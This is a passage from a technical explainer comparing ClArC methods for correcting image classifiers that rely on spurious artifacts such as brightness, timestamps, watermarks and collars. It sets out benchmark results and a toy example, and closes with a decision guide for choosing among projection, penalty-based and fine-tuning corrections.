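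They fine-tuned every network for ten epochs, including the uncorrected ones. For P-ClArC, they did this with ordinary training before adding the projection, so the head never adapted to the projection. All methods used pattern directions. Each table cell shows percent accuracy on clean images, then on images with the artifact. For collars, the second number comes from test photographs that already contain a collar.

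| Artifact | Network | Uncorrected | P-ClArC | A-ClArC | RR-ClArC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | VGG16 | 78.8 / 49.8 | 78.9 / 77.4 | 77.8 / 69.0 | 78.8 / 77.7 |
| Brightness | ResNet18 | 75.1 / 46.3 | 75.0 / 70.7 | 74.8 / 57.4 | 71.1 / 74.2 |
| Brightness | EfficientNet-B0 | 78.2 / 44.3 | 65.2 / 35.1 | 78.0 / 54.2 | 77.6 / 70.3 |
| Hidden message | VGG16 | 76.2 / 34.9 | 75.1 / 49.0 | 75.2 / 49.5 | 74.3 / 57.0 |
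| Hidden message | ResNet18 | 81.8 / 56.8 | 60.8 / 59.9 | 77.1 / 65.0 | 78.5 / 71.2 |
| Hidden message | EfficientNet-B0 | 84.2 / 62.9 | 19.7 / 29.6 | 77.7 / 72.8 | 78.7 / 75.6 |
| Timestamp | VGG16 | 68.7 / 43.5 | 68.3 / 62.6 | 67.7 / 60.9 | 68.5 / 62.6 |
| Timestamp | ResNet18 | 66.7 / 52.9 | 67.0 / 61.7 | 65.0 / 63.3 | 66.5 / 64.0 |
| Timestamp | EfficientNet-B0 | 73.9 / 53.2 | 74.1 / 54.6 | 71.4 / 69.9 | 73.9 / 70.8 |
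| Collar | VGG16 | 93.7 / 82.8 | 56.6 / 60.8 | 93.0 / 90.4 | 93.6 / 92.6 |
| Collar | ResNet18 | 96.8 / 58.3 | 96.5 / 64.4 | 96.1 / 62.9 | 95.8 / 75.3 |
| Collar | EfficientNet-B0 | 96.6 / 58.3 | 96.8 / 55.0 | 96.7 / 60.6 | 92.0 / 77.6 |

RR-ClArC had or tied for the highest accuracy on images with the artifact in all twelve rows. On average, it gained 18.7 points on these images and lost 1.8 on clean ones. A-ClArC gained 11.0 and lost 1.7, while P-ClArC gained 3.1 and lost 11.4.

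The averages for P-ClArC combine two very different outcomes. In four networks, it lowered clean accuracy by 13 to 65 points. In the other eight, clean accuracy fell by at most 1.1 points, and accuracy on images with the artifact rose in seven. For brightness and the timestamp in VGG16, P-ClArC did as well as RR-ClArC and required no search for $\lambda$. A user can therefore try the projection first and discard it if clean accuracy drops. This check would have missed only the collar in EfficientNet-B0, where accuracy on photographs with collars fell by 3.3 points, about one standard error.

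Dreyer and colleagues also report how often the remaining sensitivity along $v$ is positive, and RR-ClArC does better on this measure. The comparison is not informative for P-ClArC, because the projection makes the scores independent of the original activation's position along $v$, so the sensitivity of the whole corrected network is zero. The nonzero values they report presumably describe the head after the projection.

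### Correcting a single class

Timestamps are irrelevant to recognising a tench, but similar features help to recognise a digital clock or a scoreboard. Dreyer and colleagues picked the 20 ImageNet classes whose scores rose most when a timestamp was added to the image, and measured accuracy on clean images of these classes before and after correction. In VGG16, both P-ClArC and A-ClArC lowered this accuracy significantly. RR-ClArC avoided the drop when it penalised only the score for "tench", but not when it penalised the scores for all classes.

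In ResNet18, P-ClArC raised accuracy on the selected classes. Dreyer and colleagues explain that the projection moves some images forwards along $v$, which adds some of the evidence these classes depend on. The higher accuracy is a side effect of a correction meant for fish.

### When a projection needs no training

P-ClArC needs no fine-tuning if the head already classifies clean images correctly, as in Delzer and Bender's two-class sketch. To see what happens otherwise, suppose each photograph of a face has two coordinates, $s$ for the smile (0 or 1) and $q$ for the watermark (0 if faint, 1 if bold), and a positive score means "smiling".

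In the first dataset, bold watermarks occur only on unsmiling faces. The network must still use the smile to classify faces with faint watermarks, and it learns the score $s - 0.5 - 2q$. In the second dataset, nearly all smiling faces have a bold watermark and nearly all unsmiling faces have a faint one. The watermark alone is almost enough to classify them, and the network learns $0.2s + 2q - 1.1$. The projection sets $q$ to 0 in both cases.

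| Face and watermark | First dataset, uncorrected | First dataset, projected | Second dataset, uncorrected | Second dataset, projected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsmiling, faint | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1.1 | −1.1 |
| Unsmiling, bold | −2.5 | −0.5 | 0.9 | −1.1 |
| Smiling, faint | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.9 | −0.9 |
| Smiling, bold | −1.5 | 0.5 | 1.1 | −0.9 |

The projection uses exactly the right direction in both datasets. In the first, it corrects the only error, the smiling face with a bold watermark. In the second, it makes the network classify every face as unsmiling, because the network never learned to recognise a smile on a face with a faint watermark.

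The second network still contains some information about the smile, so a little training can repair it. Once $q$ is fixed at 0, changing the constant from −1.1 to −0.1 gives the right answer for all four faces. Fixing $q$ at 0.5 instead would have the same effect here without any training. This is less reliable in a real network, because few or no training images may lie near the midpoint and the head's behaviour there is unpredictable.

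A user can check which case applies by measuring the uncorrected network's accuracy on clean images of each class separately. If accuracy is poor for one class, the head needs fine-tuning.

### Little data and strong correlations

Delzer and Bender compared correction methods on the same small datasets they used to test SpRAy. Each network was a ResNet18 trained from scratch. The tasks were to recognise smiles, recognise blond hair, and tell dark squares from bright ones, healthy tissue from breast cancer metastases, and primordial from growing ovarian follicles.

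The asymmetric versions, where the artifact occurs in half of one class, resemble the example's first dataset. The symmetric versions, where it occurs in nearly all of one class and almost none of the other, resemble the second. In both types, the smallest groups had only eight training images each.

They compared P-ClArC and RR-ClArC with three other methods:

- Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO) divides the images into groups by class and artifact, and gives more weight during training to groups with a high loss.
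- Deep feature reweighting retrains only the last layer on a small set with equally many images from each group.
- Counterfactual knowledge distillation uses a generative model to edit each image until the network's prediction changes. An expert then judges whether the true class has changed. If not, the edit probably altered the artifact, and the edited image joins the training set with its original label.

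Unlike Dreyer and colleagues, Delzer and Bender fine-tuned the head after inserting the projection, which took up to 25 epochs. Their P-ClArC results therefore reflect both the projection and the training. In the symmetric versions, a model with the projection alone would probably have assigned nearly every image to one class.

The table shows average group accuracy in percent, the unweighted mean across the four groups. All methods except counterfactual knowledge distillation used the true artifact labels. A separate column shows results for P-ClArC with SpRAy labels instead, where these were usable.

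| Dataset | Uncorrected | P-ClArC | P-ClArC, SpRAy labels | RR-ClArC | Group DRO | Deep feature reweighting | Counterfactual distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 | 78.6 | 76.1 | 79.6 | 61.3 | 52.1 | 94.5 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 | 85.2 | 76.2 | 92.4 | 77.1 | 73.9 | 91.5 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 | 65.9 | 64.6 | 68.7 | 56.3 | 57.5 | 79.6 |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4 | 65.6 | – | 80.5 | 64.0 | 58.2 | 86.6 |
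| Blond hair, symmetric | 72.7 | 74.4 | – | 74.5 | 73.0 | 73.1 | 79.1 |
| Blond hair, asymmetric | 76.2 | 77.1 | – | 78.6 | 77.2 | 76.9 | 87.2 |
| Tissue, symmetric | 55.3 | 72.1 | – | 81.3 | 72.6 | 63.2 | 78.7 |
| Tissue, asymmetric | 75.4 | 81.5 | 76.5 | 75.1 | 81.0 | 81.8 | 75.4 |
| Follicles | 72.5 | 76.6 | 78.3 | 79.8 | 79.2 | 82.7 | 83.9 |

Counterfactual knowledge distillation was the most consistent, with the highest score on six of the nine datasets and an average gain of 19.4 points. RR-ClArC gained 14.3 points, P-ClArC 10.6, Group DRO 6.6 and deep feature reweighting 4.2. P-ClArC improved every network with both kinds of labels, but RR-ClArC scored slightly below the uncorrected network on the asymmetric tissue images, and with SpRAy labels its score fell from 72.5% to 68.8% on the follicles.

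Average accuracy can hide poor accuracy in one group. On the asymmetric smiling faces, P-ClArC raised worst-group accuracy from 1.0% to only 14.3%, while RR-ClArC reached 65.4% and counterfactual knowledge distillation reached 84.4%. On the asymmetric tissue images, P-ClArC with SpRAy labels raised average accuracy slightly but lowered worst-group accuracy from 42.1% to 32.2%.

Small differences in the table mean little. On the asymmetric squares, SpRAy's labels were almost all correct, yet P-ClArC scored nine points lower with them than with the true labels. Delzer and Bender attribute this mainly to choosing the settings on too few validation images. For the follicles, a filter direction did best on the validation images but scored 76.6% on the test set, where the pattern direction would have scored 81.1% with otherwise identical settings. On the asymmetric hair images, the best place to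 project was after the first convolutional layer on the validation set, but after an intermediate layer on the test set.

The comparison also favours counterfactual knowledge distillation over deep feature reweighting. In place of a human expert, counterfactual knowledge distillation used a second classifier trained on a balanced version of the data. Anyone with such a classifier could use it instead of the biased one, so the results depend on a human expert being about as accurate. The expert would have a lot of work, because the method generated four edited images for each of the roughly 1,000 originals. Bender is also the lead author of the paper that introduced the method. Deep feature reweighting had to reuse training images that the network usually classified correctly already, which left it little to learn from. Its inventors recommend separate images, and Delzer and Bender acknowledge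 that reusing training images probably made it less effective.

P-ClArC required the least computation of the three methods based on explainable AI. Fine-tuning usually took one or two minutes, while RR-ClArC sometimes needed over 200 epochs and was very sensitive to its settings.

### A decision guide

Fraunhofer HHI's *Class Artifact Compensation*, an overview by the institute that co-developed these methods, presents the four variants as serving different aims. It describes P-ClArC as extremely resource-efficient and RR-ClArC as suitable for correcting specific classes, but gives no rule for choosing between them. The experiments suggest the following order of decisions:

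1. Leave the network alone if adding the artifact to clean images of several classes barely changes the predictions. The artifact may be common in the data without affecting the network, and every correction risks some damage.
2. Try global projection (P-ClArC) if further training is impossible or too expensive, or if the aim is a quick estimate of how much the network depends on the artifact. Keep it only if predictions on clean images stay nearly the same in every class and predictions on poisoned images improve.
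3. Use reactive projection (R-ClArC) if P-ClArC corrects images with the artifact but damages clean ones, and a detector finds the artifact reliably. It suits a rare artifact and a network whose other predictions should stay as they are. If P-ClArC assigns images with the artifact to a single class, a condition only hides the failure, as in several of the 2024 experiments.
4. Fine-tune the head if the uncorrected network classifies clean images of some class poorly, or if the projection removes information that other features could replace. RR-ClArC is the better choice when enough validation images are available to set $\lambda$, and when other classes legitimately need the feature. With only a handful of such images, a projection followed by brief fine-tuning is less likely to make the network worse.
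5. Use none of these methods if no class contains images both with and without the artifact, since the direction would then include the difference between the classes. Making pairs of images may solve this. Otherwise, the user needs new training images that break the correlation, either collected or generated, as in counterfactual knowledge distillation. The same applies if the estimated direction remains poorly aligned at every layer, because both the projection and the penalty depend on it.
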